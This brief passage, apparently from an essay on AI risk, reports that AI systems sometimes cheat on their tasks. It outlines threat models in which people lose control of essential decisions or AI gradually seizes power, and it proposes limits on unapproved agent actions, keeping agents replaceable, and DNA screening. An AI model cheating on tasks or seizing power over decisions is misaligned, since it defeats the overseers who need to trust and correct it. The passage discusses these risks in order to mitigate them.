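> AI systems sometimes cheat on their tasks, although some of the newest models cheat much less. If we give capable agents wide authority, people could permanently lose control of essential decisions, or AI systems could gradually seize power over several months. Someone could also use AI to kill on a massive scale. None of these dangers depends on an AI improving itself in days or building nanomachines. Extinction is less likely than catastrophe, and would require further steps that nobody has demonstrated. We don't know how likely any of this is, but we can limit what agents do without approval, keep people able to replace them, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.
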